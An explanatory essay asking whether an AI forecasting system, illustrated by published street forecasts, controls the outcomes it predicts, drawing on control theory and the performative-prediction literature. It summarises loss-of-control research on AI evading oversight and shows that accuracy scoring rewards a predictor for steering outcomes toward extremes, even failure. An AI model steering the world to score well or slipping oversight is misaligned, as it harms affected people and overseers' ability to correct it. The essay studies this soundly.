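# Can an AI System That Predicts and Steers Outcomes Be Beyond Control, and Who Answers for What It Does?

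## The question, the two directions of control, and the basic terms

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems affect the world through what people do with their outputs. A system might estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, rank job applicants or suggest a route, and a person then lends, hires or drives accordingly. These outputs can change who gets a loan and which roads fill up, sometimes in ways nobody intended, even though the system gives no orders. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about whether such a system controls what it affects, whether people can still control the system, and who should answer for the results.

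### The street forecasts

Imagine a city with 200 shopping streets. Every January the city publishes an AI system's forecasts, which give the probability that each street will thrive. The city defines thriving as having more open shops in three years than now. One year the forecast is 80 percent for Station Road and 30 percent for Canal Street, a similar street half a mile away.

Banks use the list to price loans to small businesses, shopkeepers use it to choose premises, and city officials use it to decide which pavements to repair first. Three years later, Station Road is full and a third of the shopfronts on Canal Street are empty. Most of the forecasts come true in this way, although the system has never told anyone to do anything and no banker or official set out to empty Canal Street.

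The forecasts might come true because the system detected real differences between the streets, such as a rise in foot traffic, that would have made Station Road prosper anyway. They might also come true because money, shops and paving went to the streets with high forecasts. Both explanations can be true at once, and a record of correct forecasts does not distinguish between them.

Seoul runs a similar public service. Hannah Park described its relaunch in *Seoul City introduces Big Data-Based Commercial District Analysis Service*. The service draws on 45 types of data, provides survival rates, average sales and rents for free, recommends promising trades and areas to people who want to open a shop, and marks "rising commercial districts" on a map. The Seoul Credit Guarantee Foundation, which backs loans to small businesses, has run it since 2017 and planned to add AI forecasts of foot traffic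 from 2023. In July 2026, the newspaper Financial News used the service's data in *A Shift in Seoul's Commercial Landscape* to report that nearly 200 new dining outlets had opened in Ikseon-dong and Euljiro over five years, while growth had stalled in older dining districts such as Gangnam. The map may not have helped cause this shift, because districts popular with people in their twenties and thirties attract restaurants anyway.

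### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide the work of intelligence into prediction, which is anticipating what will happen, and steering, which is acting to bring about a particular outcome. They define intelligence by this work, whatever mechanism does it, much as one might define an engine as anything that turns other kinds of energy into motion, whether it is a rocket or a hamster wheel.

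Anyone can grade a prediction by comparing it with what happens, but the grading rule matters. Suppose that the best estimate for Station Road really is 80 percent, and that the city rewards the system with the probability it had assigned to the actual outcome. Exaggeration then pays. An announcement of 100 percent earns 1 point eight times in ten, an average of 0.8. The honest forecast earns 0.8 points eight times in ten and 0.2 points twice in ten, an average of 0.68. (Yudkowsky and Soares use the same odds and give 0.64, because they leave out the points from the less likely outcome.)

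A logarithmic score removes the incentive to exaggerate. If the forecaster announces a probability *p*, the average score is 0.8 log *p* + 0.2 log (1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 0.8. An announcement of 100 percent carries an unlimited penalty if the street fails. Unlike other rules that reward honesty, the logarithmic score also gives the same total whether two streets are treated as one question with four possible answers or as two questions in a row, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. AI developers train predictive models with this score.

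Forecasters are all tested against the same events, so good forecasters who start from the same information should drift toward the same predictions. Two excellent systems that predict the view from a window will both expect a blue or grey sky by day. Skill at steering doesn't lead to shared aims in this way, since two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled and still work for opposite results. Yudkowsky and Soares connect this to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in decision theory. Roughly, anything that pursues outcomes without waste behaves as if it had probabilities for what will happen and a utility function, which is a scale of how much each outcome is worth relative to the others. Because events can correct only the probabilities, Yudkowsky and Soares think more data and computing power tend to improve a system's predictions without making its aims any better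 for people.

Two good forecasting systems should therefore roughly agree about Station Road, while two good planning systems may disagree because they can have different goals, such as high rents or a cheap grocer near every home. The argument that forecasters will agree assumes that their forecasts don't affect the events they predict, which may not be true of published street forecasts. If a different system had favoured Canal Street, the banks might have made that forecast come true as well.

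Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that predicting well requires some steering, so nobody can count on building a superintelligence that only predicts. A physicist who wants to predict how matter behaves has to design an experiment, realise halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change the plan. Even choosing what to think about next is steering in their sense. A street system that chose where to install pedestrian counters would be steering its own data collection, which is different from steering the streets. Their argument supports the claim that a strong predictor has intermediate goals, but it would take a further argument to show that the predictor has any goal for the thing it predicts.

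Neither predicting nor steering requires a human-like mind. The stock market has no mind of its own, but it predicts prices by pooling its traders' knowledge. Today's price of a Microsoft share is a decent guide to tomorrow's because anyone who spots an error can profit by trading on it, and the trade corrects the price. The chess program Stockfish steers the game toward checkmating its human opponent, whatever moves the opponent plays. In a companion answer, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that a weaker player cannot predict Stockfish's moves but can easily predict that it will win.

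Stockfish has a clear goal, but it is less obvious that the street system has one beyond scoring well for accuracy. In a wider sense that doesn't settle this question, "steering" means making some outcomes more likely than they would otherwise be, whether or not anyone receives an instruction. The forecasts steer the city's trade in this sense if they bring shops to Station Road that would have opened elsewhere.

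### Control over the system and control by the system

Control here means, roughly, the ability to reliably bring something into the state one wants. Suppose a shopkeeper on Canal Street says, "It is beyond control." If "it" is the forecasting system, she means that people lack control over the system. Perhaps the city's staff cannot correct a faulty forecast, or are not allowed to switch the software off under the supplier's contract. If "it" is the street, she is complaining about the system's control over the street, because loans and tenants follow the published numbers whatever the traders do.

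Most writing on AI safety is about control over the system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes loss of control as the point where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The loss is active when the system gets around or opposes human oversight, and passive when people hand over important decisions because they trust the system or face competitive pressure. For example, a bank would lose control passively if it stopped reading applications from Canal Street because a rival was lending faster on the forecasts alone, even if the software did nothing new.

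Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that such discussions often confuse losing control of AI systems with losing the ability to shape the world as one wants. They argue that enough disruption can take away that ability without any AI gaining control. The traders on Canal Street could lose their ability to shape the street's future even if the system has no aim for it. The paper also treats control as relative to a particular person or group and a particular level. The mayor may be able to withdraw the whole list tomorrow. A shopkeeper cannot get anyone to review her street's number, but she still decides what she sells.

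People can have complete control over a system that itself exerts a great deal of control over others. An opinion article from the Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP, 2026) describes a dictatorship in which the ruler sets the system's objective and the police control its data. The system censors speech and restricts work and travel, exactly as its designers intended. The population is not free, even though no one has lost control of the system. A system can also be beyond control without controlling anything, such as a forecasting program that nobody can correct and whose forecasts nobody reads.

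In *Beyond control*, Hipólito and Podosky (2025) are wary of the title phrase. They argue that an AI system can look out of control without being an independent entity, and that talk of runaway machines obscures how people could govern it. For example, the shopkeeper's complaint would be true if the city had never appointed anyone to check the forecasts, but the city could fix this by appointing someone.

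### Cause, influence and command

A widely used account defines a cause as something one could change in order to change something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer. Its reading changes before a storm because air pressure affects both, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. The city could test whether its forecasts are like the barometer by picking some streets at random, altering their published numbers, and seeing whether those streets then fared differently. The random choice matters because, if officials altered the numbers after studying each street's prospects, the numbers and the outcomes could be correlated even if neither caused the other.

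Influence means affecting what happens without necessarily determining it. If a high forecast leads one extra bank to lend on Station Road, the forecast has influenced the street, even if the street would have thrived anyway. Researchers use "performativity" to mean a prediction's causal influence on what it predicts. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of Zillow, an American property website whose house price predictions affect sale prices. The influence can also work against the prediction, as *Performative Prediction* (2023) shows with traffic forecasts, because drivers who hear of a jam may go another way.

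A command is an instruction to someone whom the speaker expects to obey. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), distinguished command from counsel. A person commands "without expecting other reason than the will of him that says it", but counsels by giving reasons that appeal to the hearer's own benefit, and the hearer has no obligation to follow counsel. A street forecast is further from command than counsel is, since it does not recommend anything. But Hobbes also recognized that a binding agreement to follow counsel turns it into a kind of command. If a bank forbids its branch managers to lend on any street with a forecast below 40 percent, the managers must follow the forecast, though the order comes from the bank.

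### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Someone is morally responsible for something when it is fitting to praise or blame them for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this from causal responsibility. A young child can cause an outcome without being blameworthy, and so can an adult who flips a switch with no reason to expect the explosion that follows. A loan officer who denied loans to the shops on Canal Street may have helped cause their closure, but whether she is to blame depends partly on what she had reason to expect.

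Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), uses "actor" for the party who must explain and "forum" for the party who judges. Parliaments, courts and auditors are forums. Putting its forecasting model online would not make the city accountable in this sense, because it would not oblige anyone to answer to a particular forum. A council committee would be a forum if it could summon the head of the forecasting office, question her and cut her budget. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several. Direct orders and financial incentives also influence what people do, but they don't require people to justify it.

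Liability is a legal duty to bear the cost of a harm, or to pay a penalty for it, and a party can be liable without being morally at fault. If a court ordered the city to compensate the traders on Canal Street, the city would be liable even if no official deserved blame. *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, one of the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, notes that the three terms have different meanings across languages and cultures, and that "responsibility" can refer merely to a causal link. According to Bovens, French, German and Japanese have no exact equivalent of "accountability" and do not distinguish it from "responsibility".

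### What the example leaves open

If the forecasts did move loans and shops, was that control, or does control also require an aim and some way of correcting errors? How much can publishing a number change what it describes, and how would anyone measure the change? Can only a human agent control a street? It is also unclear whether a banker who always follows the list is still making her own decisions, and in what sense the system acts on its own. Whose control could the system be beyond, and in what respect? If Canal Street empties although nobody chose or foresaw it, is anyone to blame, who has to explain it to the traders, and who pays?

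## What it takes to control something

Whether the forecasts control Station Road depends on what banks and shopkeepers do with them and on what counts as control. Philosophers and engineers have written several exact definitions of control. Six cases show where these definitions agree and differ: a thermostat, a lottery winner, the sunrise, a schoolteacher with her class, an autofocus camera, and the system that publishes the street forecasts.

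### Driving something into a chosen state

In *Elbow Room*, his 1984 book on free will, the philosopher Daniel Dennett defined control by saying that A controls B if and only if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants it to be in. If A wants B in some state but can't put it there, A lacks control of B to that extent. Gentry (2020), in *Extended Control Systems*, points out that Dennett did not restrict "wants" to human desires, and suggests reading it as having a goal.

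A thermostat controls a room's temperature because it can bring the room to whatever temperature someone sets, such as 18 or 21 degrees, within the limits of the boiler. A lottery winner gets the numbers she wanted, but she doesn't control the draw because she has no means of making the machine draw them. People who want the sun to rise also get what they want without causing it. A schoolteacher has partial control over her class. She can usually get the pupils to be quiet, but she can't get every one of them to understand fractions.

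The word "whichever" makes the definition stricter than it looks. Suppose a low forecast scares lenders away from a street, but a high forecast attracts none. Even a system that aimed to make some streets thrive and others fail could then cause only the failures, so it would have much less control than its power to do damage suggests. The system in the example has no evident goal for either street.

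### Succeeding in different circumstances

Dennett's definition leaves open how often A has to succeed. The philosopher Shepherd (2013) addresses this in *The contours of control* with the example of Frankie, a very bad baseball player who shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits his first home run. Frankie did what he intended, but he was lucky. To judge how lucky, Shepherd imagines the ball arriving one mile per hour faster or an inch higher, or Frankie's muscles slightly more tired, and asks how often he would still hit a home run.

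Shepherd defines an agent's control over carrying out an intention as the degree to which the agent's behaviour would match the content of the intention across a large and well-chosen set of counterfactual circumstances, meaning situations that could have arisen. In all of these situations, the agent has the intention and tries to carry it out. The degree is a success rate. If a darts player aims at the bullseye in 100 such situations and hits it 11 times, his control at that level of precision is 0.11. If he lands within one inch 46 times and within five inches 82 times, his control at those levels is 0.46 and 0.82. A related definition measures success at a goal instead of an intention, which allows a fair comparison between a professional and an amateur who plan their throws differently.

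The figure depends on the choice of circumstances. A man may throw well in his own pub with his own darts and badly everywhere else, so he has more control in a narrow set of circumstances than in a wide one. In a later book, *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) adds that a set is large enough when including further circumstances would barely change the result. The lottery winner has almost no control on any reasonable choice of circumstances, because a ticket in a draw of six numbers from 49 wins the jackpot about once in 14 million tries.

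An agent can get the result it wants every time without controlling it. A priest who prays every night for the sun to rise gets his result whatever the circumstances. Shepherd doesn't credit the priest with control, because he counts only successes that the agent's own causal powers help to produce. A forecaster with a perfect record could also lack control over what it predicts, if its forecasts would all come true even if nobody read them.

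Control also depends on how the outcome comes about. Shepherd borrows an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson in which a gunman misses his victim, but the shot stampedes a herd of pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman did not control the outcome, because he got what he wanted in a way that would almost never work again. Similarly, suppose a mayor inflates the forecast for Station Road to attract lenders. The lenders ignore it, but a newspaper mocks the number and the publicity brings in shoppers, so the mayor has caused the street's recovery without controlling it.

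A thermostat has no intentions, so Shepherd's definition for agents, as worded, doesn't cover it. But he accepts that engineers and biologists rightly attribute control to systems that aren't agents, if those systems have goal-states and processes that drive them toward those states. Gentry makes this extension explicit by replacing "intention" with "goal" and keeping the rest of the definition.

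### Feedback and Powers's test

Control engineers make a measurable quantity behave as desired by adjusting another. A feedback controller senses the quantity, compares it with a reference value, and acts to reduce the difference. Gentry contrasts an ordinary toaster, which heats until its timer runs out, with an imaginary one that monitors how dark the bread is and stops at the right shade. The second toaster can adjust for frozen bread because it has feedback, which the first lacks.

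Gentry's main example is a camera with autofocus. A small mirror sends light to a sensor, where an out-of-focus subject produces two separate images. The camera calculates how far apart they are, signals the lens to move by a corresponding amount, and checks again, in less than a second. It can therefore keep sprinters sharp throughout a 100-metre race. Gentry concludes that the autofocus controls the lens, because it guides the lens to the right position, does so repeatedly as conditions change, and uses information about the current focus. The photographer in turn controls the autofocus by switching it on and pointing the camera. Gentry calls this extended control, in which the photographer delegates part of the job to a device and expects the device to do it properly.

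Feedback weakens a disturbance, as a simple model of a heated room shows. Suppose that the room would be at the outdoor temperature *d* without heating, and that a radiator valve adds *K* degrees of warmth for each degree by which the room temperature *y* falls below a reference *r*. Then *y* = *d* + *K*(*r* − *y*), which rearranges to *y* = (*d* + *Kr*)/(1 + *K*). If *r* is 20 and *K* is 9, the room is at 19 degrees when it is 10 degrees outside and at 18 degrees when it is 0 degrees outside, so a ten-degree fall outdoors cools the room by only one degree.

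William Powers, an American control theorist, turned this effect into a test in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). To test whether a system controls a variable, an investigator predicts how far a disturbance would move the variable if nothing opposed it, then applies the disturbance. If the variable moves much less than predicted, the investigator looks for an action of the system that cancels the disturbance, and checks that the cancelling stops when the system can no longer sense the variable. The last check is necessary because a marble in a bowl also rolls back after a push, although it senses nothing.

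Powers demonstrated the test with two rubber bands knotted together. One person pulls on one end while another holds the opposite end and secretly tries to keep the knot above a dot on the table. Whenever the first person pulls, the second pulls back just enough to keep the knot in place. An onlooker can discover what the second person is controlling without asking her or knowing anything about her thoughts.

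The psychiatrist and cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby described a similar comparison earlier, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He imagines choosing between two water baths by exposing each to similar heat and cold for a day, then reading the temperature records. The better bath is the one whose record shows no trace of the disturbances. But a bath that nothing disturbed could also produce a flat record, so the buyer has to know that the disturbances happened.

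By Powers's test, the forecasting system fairly clearly does not control whether Station Road thrives. Suppose a year of tram works drives customers away and lowers the street's chance of thriving by 10 percentage points. A controller meant to keep the street busy would act to bring customers back. A system built for accuracy lowers its forecast, and if banks respond by lending less, it has made the disturbance worse. If, for example, each point off the forecast lowers the street's chance by another half point, the original 10 points grow by 5, then 2.5, and so on, to a total of 20. Unlike the valve, which cut its disturbance to a tenth, the forecasts would double the effect of the tram works.

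The system does have a feedback loop, but the loop corrects the system's own forecasting errors. When forecasts differ from outcomes, retraining changes the forecasts to reduce the difference, so the street could end up emptier while the system still worked as designed.

### How many responses a controller needs

A controller with a goal and a sensor can still fail because it has too few ways to respond. Ashby's law of requisite variety describes this limit, where "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities. For example, the weather might cool a room by any whole number of degrees from 1 to 12, while the heater has three settings, which add 2, 6 or 10 degrees. The best policy is to use the lowest setting for a drop of 1 to 4 degrees, the middle one for 5 to 8, and the highest for 9 to 12. The room ends up one degree too warm, exactly right, one degree too cold or two degrees too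 cold, so the heater has reduced twelve possible temperatures to four.

Whichever three settings are used, the twelve disturbances lead to at least four different temperatures. Under any one setting, different amounts of cooling leave the room at different temperatures, so each setting can produce a given temperature for only one disturbance. Three settings can produce that temperature for at most three disturbances, so twelve disturbances lead to at least four temperatures. In general, *r* disturbances and *c* responses leave at least *r*/*c* outcomes. Ashby also wrote the law with logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. The variety of the outcomes is then at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses. Here the minimum is log₂ 12 − log₂ 3 = 2 bits, or four outcomes.

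The calculation assumes that no two disturbances have the same effect under the same response. In practice, some often do, because something passive absorbs part of the variety, as a tortoise's shell does with bites and blows. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page in an online reference work on cybernetics, subtracts a further term for this buffering. If insulation reduced the twelve disturbances to six pairs, with both disturbances in a pair having the same effect, the minimum number of outcomes would fall from four to two.

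Ashby stressed that the law doesn't depend on experiment, because it concerns which arrangements of a table are possible, and that no new invention could overturn it. But the law sets only the minimum variety a controller needs, and meeting it doesn't guarantee good results. For example, a heater that could add 0, 1 or 2 degrees could also hold the room to four temperatures, but they would be 1, 4, 7 and 10 degrees below the target.

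The street system can print any of 101 whole percentages for each of 200 streets, but much less of this variety counts under two distinctions that Chin and colleagues make. The first is about timing. A thermostat that read the temperature once a year would not keep a room comfortable, however powerful the boiler, and a list that comes out every January can't respond to a street that gets into trouble in March. The second is between what a system is capable of doing and what it will actually do, and they hold that only the latter counts toward requisite variety. The street system could print any list, but it will print the one it calculates to be most accurate, whether or not another list would be better for Canal Street.

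### Whether a controller has to predict

Extra responses are useful only if the controller picks the right one in time. The radiator valve acts only after the room has cooled, so the room settles slightly below 20 degrees. Ashby contrasts this with a mouse that reacts to the threat of a cat and reaches its hole before the claws strike. Prediction helps by letting a controller act before a disturbance does its damage.

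Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, offered a theorem that any regulator which is "maximally both successful and simple" must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, which means, roughly, that the two share a structure. Designers had regarded building a model of the system as one option among many. If the theorem is right, anyone who wants to control a street needs to be able to model it.

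The theorem proves less than its title suggests. In its setting, the state of the system and the regulator's response together determine the outcome, and the regulator's job is to make the outcome vary as little as possible. Suppose two responses to some state of the system would lead to the same outcome. A regulator that chooses between them at random does as well as one that always chooses the same response, but it is needlessly complicated. A regulator without such complications gives one fixed response to each state. That rule is all that "model" has to mean here, and it needn't contain any forecast of what the system will do next.

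Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, object that Conant and Ashby's proof covers only good regulators that aren't needlessly complex. The blog post *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* dismisses the main theorem as correct but trivial. Chin and colleagues cite Conant and Ashby for the claim that a decision-maker needs a good model of its environment. Having one is sensible in a complicated environment, but the theorem doesn't prove that it's necessary.

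Virgo and colleagues change what it means to have a model and prove a replacement theorem that covers every good regulator. They treat the controller and its environment as two connected machines and mark some of their combined states as good. The controller is a good regulator if the pair can start in some collection of good states and never leave it. For example, the collection for a thermostat might include "heater on" together with any room temperature from 19 to 22 degrees. An observer can then describe a thermostat with its heater on as believing that the room is between 19 and 22 degrees. The theorem guarantees that beliefs assigned this way always change consistently as the thermostat acts and takes new readings, though some of the information available to it may be lost.

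Even a doorstop has a model by this standard. It has only one state, so the observer assigns it one belief about the door, which never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and contrast it with a detective's, who revises her beliefs with every clue. Artificial-life researchers have built many simple machines that do their jobs with no apparent model, and the theorem still applies to them because it counts any model, however trivial. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers should always begin with a model.

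Neither theorem implies that a system with a good model of something controls it. A meteorologist may have a superb model of a hurricane but no control over it. The street system could likewise predict 200 streets perfectly without regulating any of them. A council office could use its forecasts to regulate the streets, repairing pavements and cutting rents wherever the forecast fell, but the office would choose the goal and take the action.

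### Choosing the goal

Ashby assumed throughout his book that someone or something had already set the goal, such as keeping an incubator hot or a refrigerator cold. He described a controller that picks the target and a regulator that holds the outcome there despite disturbances. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control over the outcome.

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve those goals reliably, so choosing the goal is part of control. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a range of such states. Under this definition, a lottery winner doesn't control the result, because nobody can reliably win a fair lottery, although winning is physically possible. Nobody controls the sunrise either, because it will happen whatever anyone does. How plausible a goal must be and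 how reliably it must be achieved depend on the context, so the definition covers a wide range of cases but provides no figure to compare with Shepherd's success rates.

They call whatever sets a goal an "entity" and whatever it uses to reach the goal a "system". The thermostat is only a system, because a person decided how warm the office should be, and that person controls the temperature. The schoolteacher is an entity whose goal is to get her pupils through the curriculum. Her system consists of presentations, assignments, tests and classroom rules. She is also part of that system, since her beliefs and temperament affect how well the lessons work.

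Some social theorists would deny that the teacher controls anything. Watson and Brezovec (2025), whom Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that outsiders can disturb a social system but never direct it, because such systems run on their own internal logic. They recommend observing how a system works and shaping its conditions instead. Chin and colleagues reply that anyone who reliably gets the desired result this way is in control, if imperfectly. The reply is persuasive about the teacher, because she can teach her pupils fractions without directing everything they do.

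It is harder to say why a thermostat can't be an entity. Chin and colleagues let companies, research fields and some AI systems count as entities without being conscious. They are also willing to infer goals from behaviour, and a thermostat's behaviour suggests one. The best reason to exclude it is their requirement that an entity be able to change its goals. A job seeker who keeps getting rejected may decide to retire early, but a thermostat connected to a broken boiler will keep signalling for heat.

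### The six cases compared

Chin and colleagues discuss the thermostat, the lottery, the sunrise and the teacher, and Gentry applies Dennett's and Shepherd's definitions to the autofocus. The other verdicts in the table come from applying each definition as worded.

| Case | Dennett | Shepherd | Feedback control | Chin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, over room temperature | Yes | Yes, if a goal can replace an intention | Yes | No, a person sets its goal |
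| Lottery winner, over the draw | No | Almost none | No | No, success is not reliable |
| Anyone, over the sunrise | No | No, their efforts don't cause it | No | No, it is a foregone conclusion |
| Teacher, over what the class learns | In part | To a measurable degree | Yes, if she checks progress and adjusts | Yes |
| Autofocus, over the lens | Yes | Yes, if a goal can replace an intention | Yes | No, people set its goal |
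| Forecasting system, over a street | No, it has no goal for the street | No, for the same reason | No, it corrects its forecasts | No, it sets no goal for the street |

The definitions disagree mainly about whether a controller must choose its own goal. The thermostat and the autofocus pass if the goal may come from someone else, but fail if they have to choose it themselves. The definitions also disagree about the teacher, but only because some measure partial success and others don't.

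Under all four definitions, the forecasting system does not control the streets, even if its forecasts have a large effect on them. This is because it has no goal for the streets, and a small change to the example would reverse the conclusion under most of the definitions. Suppose that the city rewarded the system for the number of open shops, updated the list every week, and let the system publish whatever numbers brought in the most tenants. A shopkeeper reading the list might not notice any difference. But if this worked reliably, the system would control the streets under Dennett's definition, the one from control engineering, and Shepherd's with Gentry's amendment. Chin and colleagues would say that the city was in control, unless the system had begun to set its own goals.

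### Control without commands

The definitions differ, but they share three requirements. The controller must have an aim, whether or not it chose that aim. It must achieve the aim reliably, which rules out the lottery winner. Its actions must also depend on what would otherwise go wrong, so that it would have acted differently if the weather, the runners or the pupils had been different.

None of the definitions mentions commands. Ashby describes a regulator that must obey its controller, but the controller can set the target just by turning a dial. Commands are central to some specialised meanings of "control", such as the military one that Chin and colleagues quote, in which control is a commander's authority over subordinate organisations. Their example of a delivery company shows that much control is possible with few orders. The company sets routes and schedules and pays a bonus for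 meeting a delivery target, but it leaves the driving to the drivers. The parcels arrive on time because the drivers have their own reasons to deliver them.

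## How a prediction can steer what it predicts

The forecasting system has no goal for Station Road, but its forecasts may still change what happens there, and changing the street can be the easiest way for it to score well on accuracy. The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, described part of this problem in 1928. He argued that theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible, because a forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that would make the forecast wrong.

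### Forecasts that come true after publication

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, studying prices, and Herbert Simon, studying elections, replied that forecasters can allow for the effect of publishing a forecast. *Performative Prediction* gives a simple version of their argument. Let *ŷ* be the forecast and *R*(*ŷ*) the outcome that follows once people have heard it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast comes true if *R*(*ŷ*) = *ŷ*. The graph of *R* is a curve in a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. On the diagonal that rises from the bottom-left corner, the outcome equals the forecast. The curve starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true after publication.

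The argument works only if outcomes respond continuously to forecasts, so that a small change in the forecast leads to a small change in the outcome. Suppose instead that the city repaves only the streets with a forecast below 50 percent, and that repaved streets have a 70 percent chance of thriving while the others have a 30 percent chance. The city then can't publish an accurate forecast, because any forecast below 50 percent is too low and any other is too high.

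Several different forecasts can also each be correct once published. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each match the actual risk once published. Under their formula, a newspaper that starts at 55 percent and keeps revising its forecast to match the actual risk ends up at 10 percent. If it starts at 65 percent, it ends up at 90. Both final forecasts are honest, but the bank is much safer when the forecast is 10 percent.

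People who act on a forecast can bring about the outcome it predicts or prevent it, and some forecasts are useful because they lead to prevention. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two hospital models. A forecast that a patient will probably die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. A forecast that a patient will soon be back in hospital can lead to follow-up care that prevents the return, so effective care makes the model look less accurate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then give those pupils extra help.

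### Stable and optimal predictors

Perdomo and colleagues introduced this problem to machine learning in 2020 under the name performative prediction. Developers normally look for the model with the lowest average loss on a fixed distribution of data, where the loss measures how wrong each prediction is. In performative prediction, the data depend on which model the developer deploys. A function called the distribution map takes a model's settings, *θ*, and returns *D*(*θ*), the distribution of the data once that model is in use. The map doesn't specify how the model changes the data. Banks might lend more on streets with high forecasts, or loan applicants might change their payment patterns to look more creditworthy. In the map's basic form, a given model always produces the same data, regardless of which models people encountered before.

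Let *D*(*θ*) be the data distribution that results from deploying model *θ*, and let Risk(*θ*, *D*) be the average loss of *θ* on a distribution *D*. A model *θ* is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average loss on *D*(*θ*). It is performatively optimal if it minimises Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)), where each model is evaluated on the data that its own deployment would produce.

Suppose a street's chance of thriving is 0.1 + 0.8*p* when the city publishes the forecast *p*, and the loss is the expected squared error. The forecast *p* = 0.5 is stable, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. Its loss is 0.25, because it is off by 0.5 whether the street thrives or fails.

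Ordinary retraining moves toward this forecast. If the city publishes 80 percent for many such streets, 74 percent of them thrive, so the next model forecasts 74 percent and the one after that forecasts 69 percent. Forecasts that start at 30 percent climb toward 50 in the same way. Each round removes a fifth of the remaining distance, but outcomes take three years to observe, so halving the distance takes about nine years. *Performative Prediction* proves more generally that retraining converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model, relative to how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best settings.

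A developer can check whether a model is stable by collecting data while the model is in use and seeing whether any other model fits that data better. *Performative Prediction* compares stable models to echo chambers, because no other model fits the data they produce any better, even when another model would have a much lower loss after deployment. Optimality is harder to check because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the developer would need to know how every other model would perform on the data that model would itself produce.

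### Learning and steering

In the street example, the stable forecast, *p* = 0.5, has the highest loss. If the city publishes *p* = 1, the street's chance of thriving rises to 0.9, so the forecast is wrong one time in ten and its loss is 0.10. Publishing *p* = 0 lowers the chance to 0.1 and also gives a loss of 0.10. The loss for any forecast is 0.1 + 0.6*p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at *p* = 0.5 and falls as *p* approaches 0 or 1.

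*Performative Prediction* splits the loss after deployment into two terms. If *φ* is the model that was in use before, then

Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) = Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*)) + [Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) − Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*))].

The learning term, Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*)), measures how badly the new model fits the world as it was. The steering term, in square brackets, is the change in loss that comes from changing the world. "Steering" here is narrower than making some outcomes more likely, because an influence counts only if it changes the loss. The table applies this split to a street whose old forecast was 0.5.

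| New forecast | Chance that the street thrives | Learning term | Steering term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 | −0.10 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.31 | −0.10 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.10 |

For the street as it was, a forecast of 1 has twice the loss of the old forecast. But publishing it makes the street so much more predictable that the total loss falls to 0.10. The same is true of a forecast of 0. Scoring forecasts on accuracy therefore favors making the outcome nearly certain, whichever outcome it is. A tiny difference can decide which one is favored. If the chance of thriving were 0.09 + 0.8*p*, publishing 0 would lose 0.09 and publishing 1 would lose 0.11, so a disadvantage of one percentage point would be enough for the most accurate forecast to be the one that makes the street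 likely to fail.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't generally solve this. Under the logarithmic score, the best forecast is either about 96 percent, which makes the street's actual chance 87 percent, or about 4 percent, which makes it 13 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a similar case exists for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning any rule under which only an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts don't affect the outcome. They also show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score almost never matches what the forecaster expects to happen after publishing it.

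*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) traces the problem to the fact that all these rules give higher scores on average when the true probabilities are more extreme. Hudson illustrates where this could lead by noting that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one."

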